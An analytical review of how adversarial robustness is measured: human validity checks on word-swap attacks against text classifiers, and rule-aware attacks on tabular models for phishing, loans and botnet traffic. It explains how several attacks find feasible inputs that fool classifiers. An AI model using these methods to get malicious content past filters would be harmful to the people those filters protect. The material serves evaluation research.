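Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked directly about the label. Their 378 participants read film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word-swap attacks. They labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it:

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
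|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers gave 28% of the altered texts a label different from the original label. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, because they did the same for 11% of the unaltered texts, and statistical methods can allow for it. For the first four attacks in the table, the difference between altered and unaltered texts was not statistically significant. Those four include TextFooler, whose altered texts fail Hauser and colleagues' test of meaning about 96% of the time.

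The figures for BAE and CLARE are harder to interpret because readers had to choose "positive" or "negative" even if a text made no sense. Readers guessing at random would match the original label half the time. If readers understood the remaining texts as well as the originals, 55.4% agreement could mean that the attacks reversed the label of about 43% of the texts, or that they made about 86% unreadable. Both kinds of text are invalid, so the range for λ is wide. Adding an "unclear" option would narrow it.

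Text length probably matters too. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) reported that people's accuracy was only 2% lower on altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. IMDB reviews can be long, and a long review usually contains many clues to the writer's opinion, so a few bad swaps are less likely to reverse that opinion.

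### The benchmark that discarded 90%

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human judgement to build a test set, known as AdvGLUE. They applied 14 attack methods to a standard collection of language tasks and reported that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled people. Their detailed figures give a different picture. These are the averages for five attacks that alter words or characters in sentences from film reviews:

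| What happened to the successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed because they didn't also fool two other networks | 61.5% |
| Removed because they changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Removed because fewer than four of five people agreed on a label | 8.1% |
| Removed because people agreed on a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

Most of the discarded examples were removed before anyone read them. An attack that fools only one network may still be a valid test of that network, so its removal at the first stage isn't evidence that it was invalid. People saw about 22.5% of all the examples and rejected 53% of those they saw, or 12.0% of the total. By the same calculation, they rejected between 58% and 71% of the examples they saw on the other four tasks.

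Even 53% probably overstates the damage done by the attacks, because requiring four of five people to agree is a strict rule. On unaltered film reviews, the average worker gave the correct label 89.2% of the time. If five such workers make mistakes independently, the rule would reject about 9% of these reviews. For MNLI, a harder task on which workers averaged 80.4%, it would reject about 25% of unaltered examples.

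People rejected 22% of the film-review examples they saw from TextBugger, which misspells words, and 63% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. TextFooler's success rate on these reviews was 95.4% before any filtering and 9.0% afterwards. The 9.0% figure underestimates how often valid attacks succeed, because it excludes those that didn't fool the other networks. If 37% of all TextFooler's successes were valid, the same share as among those people saw, its success rate would be about 35%. That may be somewhat high, because people saw only the examples with few changed words.

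The network ELECTRA averaged 93.16 on the original tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE, but the second score isn't robust accuracy in the usual sense. The generated part of AdvGLUE contains only attacks that had already fooled three other networks, and it leaves out every original on which the attacks failed. AdvGLUE scores are therefore useful for comparing networks on difficult, mostly valid examples, but they don't show how often an attack on a random sentence would succeed.

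### How RobTest weights its scores

Chen and colleagues argue that no single similarity limit suits every kind of attack. A limit strict enough to stop bad synonyms may also reject readable typing errors. Their testing program, RobTest, instead gives less weight to heavily altered text, in these steps:

1. The evaluator chooses from eight kinds of change. Three alter characters, three alter words, and two restructure the sentence or add irrelevant text.
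2. RobTest measures the size of each change. For typing errors by an attacker, this is the number of edited characters divided by the length of the text. For word swaps, it is the share of words changed. For whole sentences, it is one minus the cosine between the old and new embeddings.
3. It generates many altered versions of each original at several sizes. In the researchers' experiments there were at least 100 versions per original at each size.
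4. At each size, it calculates an average score, which is the share of versions classified correctly, and a worst-case score, which is the share of originals with no misclassified version.
5. It combines the scores for the different sizes into one, with the most weight on the smallest changes.

To carry out the last step, RobTest starts with the score for the largest change, θ₁, and works towards the smallest:

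*V*₁ = θ₁, and then *V*ₜ = β × *V*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

The researchers set β to 0.5. These are the worst-case scores for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film reviews with typing errors that follow fixed rules:

| Characters changed | Worst-case score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.5% | 1/2 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 1/4 |
| 20% | 2.1% | 1/8 |
| 30% | 0.4% | 1/16 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 1/32 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1/64 |
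| 60% | 0.1% | 1/64 |

The final score is 21.4%, and all but 0.3 points come from the first two rows. The score depends heavily on β and would be 30.6% with β at 0.2 and 9.6% with β at 0.8. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β to emphasise heavily altered text in high-stakes uses, but in their formula a smaller β reduces that emphasis.

To check whether larger changes are less valid, the researchers had three people vote on 50 successful attacks of each kind and size. An output counted as valid if the original label still applied and the part of the text that determined the label kept its meaning. The votes support the general idea but also show a weakness in the weights:

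| Kind of change | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors by an attacker | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Different word endings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Words suggested by a language model | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |

RobTest applies the same weights to all of these kinds of change. They happen to work well for typing errors, where weighting the four sizes that appear in both tables by the share of valid outputs gives 21.1%, almost the same as the official score. For word endings, they reduce the weight of large changes even though these are nearly always valid. For synonyms, they give the most weight to a score whose successful attacks are mostly invalid. RobTest doesn't check or remove individual texts, so errors caused by invalid texts stay in the score. The researchers suggest using the human votes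 as weights in future.

Invalid versions also affect the two scores in step 4 differently. The average score counts every invalid version. The worst-case score counts an original as failed if any version fools the classifier, so the failure is correct as long as at least one of the versions that fool it is valid. If ten versions of a review fool the classifier and each independently has a 44% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 99.7%. If only one version fools it, the chance is 44%. Invalid inputs therefore distort the worst-case score most for originals that are hard to attack.

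Whether swapping more words makes a sentence less valid isn't settled. Dyrmishi and colleagues examined changes to up to 40% of the words and found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers gave the original label. This may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, because their raters also required the meaning to survive. One badly chosen word can reverse a label, and further nonsensical swaps may have little added effect on it.

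### Does a valid attack have to look natural?

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that adversarial text often needs to sound natural. Fake news and phishing messages have to persuade a reader as well as get past a filter, and a reader who notices strange wording may not believe the message. In one of their examples, an altered fake news story refers to "Donald Hobo". They conclude that text readers find unnatural is not a relevant threat to systems that interact with people, though they add that the right criteria depend on the situation.

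Other researchers reply that real writers often make visible changes. Chen and colleagues deliberately include obvious typos in RobTest, because ordinary users make them and attackers can too. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally copied document, whose readers know that someone has altered it to get past a filter and don't mind as long as they can still understand it.

The reply is right about the classifier's score. If someone misspells an insult to get past a hate-speech filter and the target still understands it, the filter has failed. A clumsy phishing message may fool fewer people than a polished one, but a filter that calls it harmless is still wrong. Awkward wording reduces an attack's damage but doesn't by itself make the input invalid.

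Requiring natural text would also discard a lot of valid material. Readers gave TextFooler's outputs the original label 85.9% of the time and didn't suspect a computer was involved 38.5% of the time, so between 24% and 38.5% of the judgements met both conditions. Requiring both would also reject between 21% and 33% of the judgements on unaltered texts.

The suspicion figures are probably also higher than they would be in ordinary life, such as when someone reads reviews on a website, because the questionnaire began by explaining that a program can alter texts by replacing words. Half of the texts in its first part were also altered.

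One of the study's findings about naturalness may be reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But readers had to say whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, the two percentages are swapped, and readers were more suspicious of texts with bad grammar. That would also explain why CLARE apparently had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone (53.8%) but the fewest new errors when they also saw the originals (16.4%).

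Natural wording doesn't make an attack valid either. Readers were less suspicious of outputs from BAE and CLARE than of those from most other attacks, but gave them the original label least often. Changing "love" to "hate" in a review, for example, can leave it fluent but reverse its meaning.

Even if clumsy text is acceptable, readers may not be able to recover its meaning. Chen and colleagues' raters accepted 94% of the attacks that changed a tenth of the characters, but only 26% of those that changed three tenths. The researchers' own examples are open to dispute. They list a TextBugger output with "grwat lezps of fith" as invalid, although many readers would probably recognise "great leaps of faith" and still call the review positive.

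## How many attacks on tabular data survive the rules of the domain?

A program can check much of a loan application, for example by rejecting a row that describes someone who started work at eight, whereas people have to judge whether an altered review still deserves its label. Ordinary attacks on tabular data rarely pass such automatic checks. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) ran projected gradient descent on three datasets, and at least 95% of the altered records broke a rule mined from the data. The models may still be vulnerable, because an attack that searches among permitted records often finds damaging changes that the ordinary attack missed.

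### The rules on a loan record

Take again the 24-year-old applicant who has worked for five years and rents a flat. Suppose that she also has three open credit accounts and wants to borrow 12,000 over 24 months, interest-free, at 500 a month. Her record has to obey several kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | The lender copies her age from an identity card | Age falls from 24 to 18 |
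| Range and data type | The number of open accounts is a whole number, zero or more | 3 accounts become 2.6 |
| One category only | Exactly one of "rents" and "owns" is 1 | "Rents" becomes 0.9 and "owns" 0.1 |
| Relation between features | Years of employment are at most age minus 16 | Employment rises from 5 years to 10 |
| Formula | The monthly payment is the loan divided by the number of months | The loan falls to 9,000 and the payment stays at 500 |

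The housing rule comes from storing each category in its own column, which is called one-hot encoding.

An attack can satisfy the first three kinds of rule without using the rest of the record. It can leave the age alone, round the number of accounts and pick a single housing category. Relations and formulas are harder to satisfy, because a change to one column may require a change to another. This applicant's years of employment can rise to at most eight, and a loan of 9,000 requires a monthly payment of 375.

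Real datasets have similar rules. A host name can't be longer than the web address that contains it. Network packets can't exceed 1,500 bytes, and an attacker can't reduce the number of connections the network has recorded.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

A yes-or-no check gives an attack no direction in which to move. A penalty does, because it is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. These are natural choices:

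| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *A* is at most *B* | The larger of 0 and *A* − *B* |
| *A* equals *B* | The absolute difference between *A* and *B* |
| Rules *P* and *Q* must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| *P* or *Q* must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe an earlier attack, CPGD, that combines these penalties with a measure of the classifier's error. At each step it tries to increase

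*L(x′)* = error(*x′*) − the sum of the penalties for *x′*

Suppose that raising the applicant's employment to ten years gives an error of 3.0, and raising it to eight gives 2.0. Ten years is two more than the rule allows, so the first change scores 3.0 − 2 = 1.0. The second breaks no rule and scores 2.0, so the attack selects it. But if the programmer measures the penalty on the rescaled employment column, where 50 years count as 1, the penalty is only 0.04. The infeasible change then scores 2.96, and the attack selects it instead. A penalty therefore makes an attack less likely to break the rules but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

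CPGD often fails for similar reasons, because it has to fool the classifier and satisfy the rules at the same time. After every step, Simonetto and colleagues' improved version, CAPGD, recalculates any column that a formula determines. It also halves its step size when progress stalls, and starts from both the original record and a random one nearby.

Another attack, MOEVA, uses a genetic algorithm. It combines and randomly alters a population of candidate records, then keeps those that best fool the classifier while changing little and breaking few rules. MOEVA works even where small steps give no useful direction, but it takes longer. Constrained Adaptive Attack, or CAA, runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

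### How many altered records break learned rules?

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned the rules of a domain from data, using a method proposed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The program starts with a huge list of possible rules and deletes every rule that any genuine record breaks.

For example, suppose the genuine records of network traffic contain four combinations of protocol and service: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. The rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" is kept because all four records satisfy it, and it correctly excludes SSH over UDP. A similar rule excludes NTP over TCP.

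In their experiments, however, Sheatsley and colleagues allowed each rule to name only one value per feature, such as "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS". They wanted the loosest rules, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. In the example, every such rule contradicts at least one of the four genuine records, so the program would delete all the rules and accept SSH over UDP.

The researchers tested neural networks on NSL-KDD, a set of network-traffic records with 11 features left after redundant ones were removed, and on a set of phishing and legitimate websites with 10 features. They learned 5,330 rules for the traffic and 1,995 for the websites. Up to 82% of all the records that projected gradient descent produced broke at least one rule. When the attack ran for more than ten steps, each changing a continuous feature by at most a hundredth of its range, the share was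 at least 60% on both datasets. Because the rules were loose, the true share of infeasible records may have been higher.

The number of altered features seems to matter. Sheatsley and colleagues also wrote an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step, and after ten steps at most 10% of the records it altered broke a rule.

They then repaired the infeasible records with a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of rules. Enforcing the rules raised the phishing detector's accuracy by up to 34% (apparently percentage points). They concluded that domain constraints make models more robust.

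Part of this increase arises because the researchers counted a record as correctly classified if the solver couldn't repair it. The solver could change at most a fifth of the features, or two of the ten in the phishing data. Within that limit, it failed to repair about 40% of the phishing records produced by projected gradient descent.

According to Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary of the published result, 60% of records obeyed the rules after repair, and all of those still fooled the model. If so, every correct answer in the final score came from a record that the solver couldn't repair, and a better solver might have repaired some of them. However, Sheatsley and colleagues report that when the attack took few steps, the model correctly classified many of the repaired records, so repair also undid some attacks.

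Their general conclusion is still right in that rules can only take options away from an attacker, so a model's true robust accuracy can't be lower within the rules than without them. How much higher it is remains an open question, and a weak attack or a limited repair will exaggerate the difference.

### Four scores for the same model

In a hypothetical example, a model correctly classifies 100 loan records. An ordinary attack changes its answer on 80 of them, but only 10 of those 80 altered records follow the domain's rules. A repair program modifies the other 70 so that they follow the rules, and the model still misclassifies 25 of them. An attack that searches only for records that follow the rules succeeds on 45 of the 100 originals.

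| Method | Originals with a successful attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no correction | 80 | 20% |
| Filtering, with infeasible outputs counted as failed attacks | 10 | 90% |
| Repair | 10 + 25 = 35 | 65% |
| Constraint-aware search | 45 | 55% |

The filtered figure of 90% overstates the model's robustness by at least 35 points, because the constraint-aware search found damaging permitted changes for at least 35 originals on which filtering had counted the attack as a failure.

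When evaluators count infeasible outputs as failed attacks, any error from filtering makes the robustness score too high. Every remaining success is real, provided the rules are right, but any number of other successful attacks may be missing. Repairing the outputs and searching within the rules also give upper bounds on robustness, because repair usually tries only a few ways of fixing each record and the search may overlook a damaging change.

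An evaluator could instead calculate valid-only accuracy, but that requires knowing how many of the 20 altered records that didn't fool the model were feasible. If one in eight were feasible, as among the other 80, the model would average 2.5 correct answers out of 12.5 feasible records, or 20%. If all 20 were feasible, it would score 20/30, or 67%. The same filtered data can produce a score of 20% or 90%, depending on how the evaluator treats the infeasible records, so a report should state which convention it uses.

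### What the rule-aware attacks found

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five kinds of neural network designed for tables. They attacked only the class that matters most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses or botnet traffic, and they counted any infeasible output as correctly classified. The ranges below cover the five networks with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Features | Relations between features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under CAA |
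|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing addresses) | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| LCLD (loans) | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| WiDS (survival in intensive care) | 186 | 30 | 72.3–79.7% | 5.3–63.8% |

The rules alone protected few of these models. Even under the 360 rules for botnet traffic, CAA lowered the accuracy of one network, TabNet, from 96.1% to zero, though two others lost no accuracy.

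The direct test of filtering is in Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark with more than 200 models. They ran an attack that knew nothing about the rules and one that did, and scored both in the same way. The score for the first attack is therefore a filtered score. These are the results for phishing addresses, again with ordinary training:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Filtered score | Score under the rule-aware attack |
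|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

For RLN, the gap is much larger than in the invented example. The ordinary attack found a feasible damaging change for 4.3% of the phishing addresses, while the rule-aware attack found one for 83.6%. Filtering therefore missed about 95% of the addresses known to be vulnerable.

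Filtering also changed the ranking. RLN and TabTransformer came first and second on the filtered score but fourth and fifth under the stronger, rule-aware attack. A developer choosing a phishing detector by its filtered score would have picked RLN, although STG withstood the rule-aware attack more than five times as often.

On the loan data, the filtered score was useless as a measure of robustness. It equalled clean accuracy to the nearest tenth of a point for all five networks, because the ordinary attack produced almost no feasible records that fooled them. The rule-aware attack reduced the accuracy of four of the networks to below 8%. TabNet showed the same pattern on botnet traffic, where its clean accuracy and filtered score were both 96.1% and its rule-aware score was zero.

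The gap between the filtered and rule-aware scores is sometimes small. After adversarial training, RLN's two scores on phishing addresses were 56.6% and 56.2%. But VIME, after the same kind of training, had a filtered score of 65.5% on loans and a rule-aware score of 10.4%. An evaluator can't tell from the filtered score alone whether the gap is large.

On a fifth dataset, of computer programs described by 24,222 features, adversarial training seemed to make little difference. All the networks, whether trained ordinarily or adversarially, kept at least 92% accuracy under the rule-aware attack. Either the networks are robust or the attack doesn't work well with so many features, and the scores don't distinguish the two.

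Robust accuracy can also mislead when a benchmark attacks only one class. VIME, when trained partly on synthetic botnet records generated by CTGAN, labelled essentially all traffic as malicious. Its robust accuracy was 100%, because the benchmark attacked only malicious traffic and no attack changed the label, but its accuracy on the whole test set was 0.7%. The main comparisons exclude such models, but anyone using the detailed scores has to check overall accuracy as well.

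### Knowing the rules isn't enough

A constraint-aware attack can still be weak. CPGD, CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA all take the domain's rules into account, but TabTransformer's robust accuracy on phishing addresses was 91.9% under CPGD, compared with 10.9% under CAPGD, 18.2% under MOEVA and 8.9% under CAA. An evaluator who used only CPGD would have reported almost no vulnerability. Across the four datasets and five networks, CPGD succeeded on 132 original records, while CAPGD succeeded on all of those and thousands more.

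The best attack depends on the data. CAPGD was stronger than MOEVA against all five networks on the intensive-care data, but against only two of the five on loans. On the botnet data, CAPGD had no effect and only MOEVA worked. CAA combines the two attacks. On phishing addresses, it took 17 seconds against TabTransformer, compared with 75 for MOEVA alone.

Robust accuracy also depends on how long the search runs. On botnet traffic, with the same perturbation budget and rules, RLN's robust accuracy was 94.0% when MOEVA ran for 100 generations, below 40% with 200, and zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG stayed robust even in the longer search.

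### How CaFA mines rules and repairs records

Writing hundreds of rules by hand takes expert knowledge, so Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA, a system that finds them automatically. It looks for denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that can't all hold for a pair of records. For example, two interest-free loans can't have the same amount and number of months but different monthly payments. CaFA checks an altered application by comparing it with a genuine one. If the genuine loan is 12,000 over 24 months at 500 a month, any altered record with that amount and term must also have a payment of 500.

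CaFA works in three stages:

1. It mines constraints from the training data and tolerates a violation rate of up to 1% for each, so that a few odd records don't eliminate a useful rule. It ranks the results, giving preference to short rules with plenty of support in the data. The researchers kept 5,000 rules for most experiments, each with one genuine record for comparison.
2. It attacks the model with TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent for tables. TabPGD scales each step to the range of the feature, rounds whole numbers and always selects exactly one category. It limits each numerical change to a thirtieth of the feature's range. An optional addition freezes the least useful feature after each run and tries again, so that the final attack alters fewer of them.
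3. It repairs the altered record with a solver. CaFA counts how many rules each feature's value satisfies and lets the solver change the features that satisfy the fewest. It looks for the smallest number of features that makes a repair possible, up to half of them, because each further change might restore the correct answer.

The researchers call the last stage projection, since it moves the record onto the set of permitted ones. They tested the system on phishing websites, on a bank's marketing records, where the model predicts whether a client will buy a service, and on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone has a high income. This table gives the feasible success rates against an ordinary neural network, meaning the share of all test records for which the altered version both fooled the model and obeyed the mined rules:

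| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, filtered | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, repaired | 2.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| CPGD, with penalties for the mined rules | 3.4% | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| MOEVA, searching with the mined rules | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| TabPGD, filtered | 19.3% | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| TabPGD, repaired | 67.0% | 28.4% | 32.5% |

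The last two rows compare filtering with repair after the same attack. On phishing websites, TabPGD fooled the model on 99.8% of records, but only 19.4% of its outputs obeyed the rules. After repair, 88.5% obeyed them and 78.5% still fooled the model. Repair spoiled some successful attacks but brought many more within the rules. The model therefore appears to withstand 80.7% of attacks with filtering but only 33.0% with repair.

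How well repair works depends on the attack that precedes it. Plain projected gradient descent fooled the model on every phishing record, but Ben-Tov and colleagues gave it a very large perturbation budget, and only 6.5% of its outputs obeyed the rules even after repair. Outputs obeyed the rules more often when the attack changed fewer features. With the optional freezing step, TabPGD changed about two features per successful record instead of five or six, and the share of its outputs that obeyed the rules without repair rose from 19.4% to 49.6%.

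In this study, repair after TabPGD also beat MOEVA's constraint-aware search, whereas in the invented example the constraint-aware search beat repair. Neither method is always stronger, so an evaluator should run both and count an original record as vulnerable if either finds a feasible record that fools the model.

The low success rates on the bank data may largely reflect errors the model made without any attack. Its clean accuracy there was 89.0%, and 88.3% of genuine test records obeyed the mined rules. The success rate is calculated over all test records, apparently including those the model already got wrong. If errors and rule-breaking are unrelated, an attack that changed nothing would score 11.0% × 88.3%, or about 9.7%, which is close to MOEVA's 8.8% and TabPGD's filtered 9.9%.

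The results were similar for TabNet. With repair and the freezing step, the feasible success rate was 44.1% on phishing websites, 17.6% on bank records and 43.7% on Adult. MOEVA reached 37.3%, 12.6% and 30.7% on the same datasets.

### What wrong rules do to the score

If the set of rules lacks a real rule, the evaluator counts some infeasible records as successful attacks, and the model looks weaker than it is. A false rule makes the model look stronger than it is, because the evaluator rejects some attacks that could occur.

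Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the bank data. To measure completeness, they counted how many genuine test records each set of rules accepted. To measure soundness, they took records that obeyed the set, changed them to break one of four known rules, and counted how many of the changed records the set rejected.

| Rules | Genuine records accepted | Spoiled records rejected |
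|---|---|---|
| 51,000 from Valiant's method | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, each with 500 comparison records | 14.4% | 100% |

The loosest sets accepted more than nine in ten of the spoiled records. The strictest rejected all of them, but it also rejected six out of seven real clients, so an evaluator who used it would find hardly any feasible attacks on any model. The researchers chose the set of 5,000 constraints because it had the highest harmonic mean of the two percentages.

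The choice of constraints has a large effect on the result. CaFA's feasible success rate on the bank data was about 78% with a very loose set of denial constraints and about 30% with sets close to the chosen one. If every other attack counts as a failure, the same model withstands about 22% of attacks in the first case and about 70% in the second. Some of the difference comes from infeasible records that the loose rules accepted, and some from feasible records that the stricter rules forbade. We can't tell from the two percentages in the table how much is due to each.

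The phishing data show the same effect, which helps explain the disagreement with Sheatsley and colleagues. Under rules from Valiant's method, CaFA with the freezing step had a feasible success rate of 87.6%, while Sheatsley and colleagues had reported 60% for their attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues take this as evidence that such constraints don't greatly reduce an attack's success. The stronger attack does show that the earlier work overestimated how much these rules protect a model. But the rules were loose, and under the denial constraints the same version of CaFA succeeded on 58.5% of records. Better rules may therefore protect a model more than either experiment with Valiant's method suggests.

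Evaluators can easily check whether the rules are too strict by testing them on genuine records that weren't used to mine them. When Sheatsley and colleagues did this, their rules rejected 1.7% of the network traffic and 0.45% of the websites. Missing rules are harder to detect, because the evaluator needs examples of records that can't occur, and ordinary datasets don't contain any.

Even the four known rules in the bank experiment are open to doubt. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35. That was true of 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 can open a bank account. Another requires everyone in an administrative job to have a secondary education. These are patterns among one bank's clients, so a set of rules that accepts an exception may be right to do so. The figure of 75.1% for rejected records therefore measures agreement with those four rules more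 than the ability to recognise impossible clients.

Mined rules can also miss the relations that matter most. When Ben-Tov and colleagues edited 11 real phishing pages according to altered records, repairing the records with mined rules produced no more working pages than changing only a few features. The miner found obvious rules, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed the subtler dependencies between the percentages of different kinds of link.

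Rules written by hand can still exclude realistic inputs. For the loan data in TabularBench, the researchers identified the relations between features themselves but set each feature's permitted range to the lowest and highest values in the training set. An applicant who earns slightly more than anyone in that set could exist, but the benchmark would treat her record as infeasible and count any attack that used it as a failure.

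## Can a score be discounted for distance and invalidity?

An evaluator could keep every successful attack and give the implausible ones less weight, instead of separating valid records from invalid ones as filtering, repair and constraint-aware search do. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), a master's dissertation at the Polytechnic of Porto, applies this idea in AURORA, an open-source program that attacks a model for tabular data and grades its robustness from 0 to 100. AURORA multiplies an attack's success rate by a discount factor that depends on how far the altered records are from the originals. In one test, this cut the success rate of an attack with invalid outputs from 100% to 0.14%. In another, it left a rate of 76% unchanged, although repairing the same attack's outputs reduced the rate to 5%.

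### How the discount works

AURORA calculates the discount in four steps:

1. It measures how far each feature moved. For a numerical feature, this is the absolute difference between the old and new values. For a categorical feature, it is the number of one-hot columns that changed, known as the Hamming distance. If an applicant switches from "rents" to "owns", two columns change, so the distance is 2.
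2. It adds a penalty for each broken category. A category is broken if a column holds a value other than 0 or 1, if more than one column is non-zero, or if all the columns are zero.
3. It takes the median distance for each feature over the records on which the attack succeeded, and adds up these medians. The sum, *D*, is the distance for the whole attack.
4. It compares *D* with a threshold, *T*, that depends on the dataset.

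Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, a follow-up to the dissertation, give the threshold as a formula:

*T* = 2 × (number of categorical features) + the sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features

The first part allows one switch in every category, and the second allows each numerical feature to move by up to its typical value.

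Write *x* for the excess distance, which is *D* − *T* or zero, whichever is larger. The discount *w* has three parts (the third is a simplified form of the published expression):

| Excess distance | Discount |
|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | *w* = 1 |
| 0 < *x* ≤ *T* | *w* = 1 − 0.9 × *x* / *T* |
| *x* > *T* | *w* = *T* / (20*x* − 10*T*) |

The adjusted success rate is the original rate times *w*. With a threshold of 10, for example, an attack at distance 10 keeps its full success rate, one at distance 15 keeps 55% of it, and one at distance 20 keeps 10%.

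Silva tested AURORA on network traffic, using two models that sort connections into harmless traffic and three kinds of cyberattack. One was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a small neural network. Silva attacked each model using 100 records, 25 from each class, all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand. Success rates for attacks that aim for any wrong class are therefore calculated over all 100 records.

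The second part of the formula applies to CatBoost under A2PM, an attack designed for tables that keeps its changes within patterns set by the user. A2PM succeeded on one record, at a distance of 1,800,154. The threshold was 1,277,308, so the excess was 522,846:

*w* = 1 − 0.9 × 522,846 / 1,277,308 = 0.63

The success rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0063, as in the published table.

The third part applies to the neural network under HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the model's answers. It starts with a heavily altered record that the model gets wrong, then moves it as close to the original as it can. It succeeded on all 100 records, with a distance of 460 and a threshold of 12.08. The excess is 447.92:

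*w* = 12.08 / (20 × 447.92 − 10 × 12.08) = 0.0014

The success rate falls from 1.0 to 0.0014, which again matches the table but contradicts the dissertation's description of the formula. The adjusted rate is 10% of the original when the distance is exactly twice the threshold, and it keeps falling towards zero as the distance grows. Silva writes that it levels off near 10% of the original for large distances. With a floor of 10%, the adjusted rate here would have been 0.10, about 70 times the published value.

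### Why the discount failed on unscaled data

The neural network needed features on similar scales, so Silva standardised its numerical inputs. CatBoost doesn't need this, and its data kept their original units. Some features, especially one called Offset, had very large typical values, which raised CatBoost's threshold to almost 1.3 million.

The difference decided how AURORA treated HopSkipJump. Silva ran the attack in its original form, which treats categories as ordinary numbers, and then in a version that repaired its outputs:

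| HopSkipJump, aiming for any wrong class | CatBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without repair | 76% | 100% |
| Distance | 802 | 460 |
| Threshold | 1,277,308 | 12.08 |
| Success rate after the discount | 76% | 0.14% |
| Success rate with repair instead | 5% | 0% |

Few of these attacks still succeed after repair makes the records obey even simple rules. The discount cut the success rate of the attack on the neural network to nearly zero but left the rate against CatBoost unchanged, because the CatBoost attack's distance of 802 is less than a thousandth of the threshold. The penalties for broken categories were too small to matter on that scale, as Silva acknowledges. The discount also left the success rate of Boundary Attack, a similar method, at 73% against CatBoost, while repair reduced it to 9%.

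A2PM was the only attack on CatBoost that AURORA discounted. Its single success was distant but, according to Silva, valid. AURORA therefore reduced the weight of a valid success and left the other attacks' invalid successes at full weight.

The distances also give the wrong impression of which records are more realistic. The median distance from the original was about 7,954 for the repaired HopSkipJump records, compared with 802 for the unrepaired ones. Silva attributes the increase to rounding during repair, but rounding to the nearest whole number moves a feature by at most half a unit, so it can explain very little of the increase. Each median covers only successful records, so the increase is probably because the five attacks that survived repair had made larger changes to begin with.

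### What went into the overall scores

AURORA combines three measures into one grade. The first is the discounted success rate of attacks that aim for any wrong class. The second is the discounted success rate of targeted attacks, which here try to make malicious traffic look harmless. AURORA calculates this rate only over records that the model didn't already classify as harmless, which in these tests means 75 of the 100. The third is the relative loss of accuracy, (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy, with no discount. The grade is

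100 − (discounted success rate + discounted targeted success rate + accuracy loss) / 3

with all three measures in per cent. For the worst-case grade, AURORA uses the highest value of each measure across all the attacks. Silva reports worst-case grades of 48 for CatBoost and 61 for the neural network, and concludes that the neural network was the more robust model.

The table gives the values behind these grades:

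| | CatBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest discounted success rate | 76% | 11% |
| Highest discounted targeted success rate | 4% | 7% |
| Highest accuracy loss, not discounted | 76% | 100% |
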